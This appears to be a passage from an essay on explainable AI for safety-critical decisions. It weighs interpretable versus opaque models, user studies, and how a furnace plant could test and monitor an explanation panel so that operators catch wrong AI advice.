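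Rudin's alternative, a model simple enough to read, removes the doubt about faithfulness but may predict less well. In Jia and colleagues' ventilator study, the best neural network scored 0.923 and logistic regression, a readable method, scored 0.827, where the score is the chance of correctly ranking a patient who is ready to come off the ventilator against one who is not. A gap of almost 10 percentage points matters when a mistake can harm a patient. But logistic regression did slightly better than three of the four opaque models, so complexity alone did not improve prediction, and a more carefully designed readable model might have closed the gap.

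People may also miss a readable model's mistakes. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* reports that people using models that emphasise explainability seem less able to identify and correct major errors, perhaps because they are overconfident. The plant would still need the trials in which operators receive wrong advice.

Pičulin and colleagues want better user studies before further progress on methods. They argue that explanations exist to serve people, so computed scores cannot establish their value. The mixed results on faithfulness and understanding support this argument. However, user studies are expensive, and an unfaithful explanation is not worth testing with 14 operators. Hullman also argues that a study that finds no benefit cannot show whether the explanation was poor or the task left no room for an explanation to help.

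Other researchers want to settle what explanations are for first. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 77 percent as proposing a new method, but only 11 percent as formally defining what the explanation should achieve. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Almost a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44 percent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet about three quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful.

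Deep learning also advanced by trial and error, long before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of its predictions, whereas explanation research has none. This is a good argument about the field, but a plant does not have to wait for a general definition. It can decide that its panel exists to help operators reject wrong advice, work out how much there is to gain, and then test the panel on people. For a single plant, the last two positions are therefore steps in the same procedure.

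### How much time the user has

Engineers who analyse a model offline need good evidence that the explanation is faithful, but they can manage with less evidence about how people react to it, because they have time to test whatever it suggests. Jia and colleagues trained one version of their ventilator model with patients who had to go back on the ventilator within 48 hours, and one version without them. They picked a patient for whom only the version without them was right, and looked for the training records that contributed most to the other version's error. Three of the top 15 records came from patients who had gone back on the ventilator, and the researchers left that group out. If the explanation had misled them, further tests on new patients could have revealed the mistake before anyone used the model.

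An operator who has only a few minutes to check advice needs the full safety case, because nobody will recheck her decision before it takes effect. The explanation should point to something she can check, and the trials should record whether she checked it. The bound she has to meet depends on what else protects the furnace: 5 percent may be acceptable if an independent device cuts the power before the lining is damaged, but even 1 percent may be too much if she is the last safeguard.

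When an alarm leaves only seconds, an operator cannot weigh reasons, so the plant should rely on tested automatic protection and a response that operators have practised. The system can save the explanation for the investigation afterwards. Ward and Habli similarly suggest that self-driving vehicles may need to provide explanations only after an incident. If a supplier still wants to show a one-line reason during the alarm, the plant should test it under the real time limit, because operators who can use it with two minutes to spare may not be able to in ten seconds.

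### After an update and in service

An update can invalidate the safety case without making the system less accurate. If retraining replaces a model that depends on sensor T1 with an equally accurate one that depends on a different sensor, operators who are used to checking T1 will check the wrong sensor. Jia and colleagues recommend generating the explanations again after an update. Engineers can also run the old and new versions on the same stored melts and compare their explanations as well as their outputs. If the important sensors or the typical errors have changed, the operators need new training and a new test. The plant should decide before the update how large a change would require this.

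*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) finds that current British healthcare frameworks offer no consistent way to record such matters in the safety case or the hazard log, which lists known dangers and the measures against them. A furnace's hazard log could include the entry "operator misreads the roof sensor's score", with the training that addresses it and the date of the last test.

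Monitoring in service can reveal that the panel has stopped working, but it cannot easily prove that the panel works. If the agent gives dangerous advice once a year, the plant would wait 60 years for 60 trials. Monitoring would also miss some failures, since operators may accept wrong advice without anyone noticing. Regular simulator drills can supply some of the missing trials. If each of the 14 operators faces one unannounced fault every three months, the plant gets 56 trials a year, equivalent to about 35 independent trials if the correlation between each operator's results is 0.2.

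Between drills, engineers can watch for changes in how often operators open the panel, check a sensor or reject advice. If operators used to reject one recommendation in ten and now reject one in fifty, the agent may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking. Engineers can find out which by having a second person review a sample of the accepted recommendations. In drills, accepting even one wrong recommendation in 60 independent trials raises the upper bound from 5 to almost 8 percent, and the claim about the furnace panel would no longer hold.
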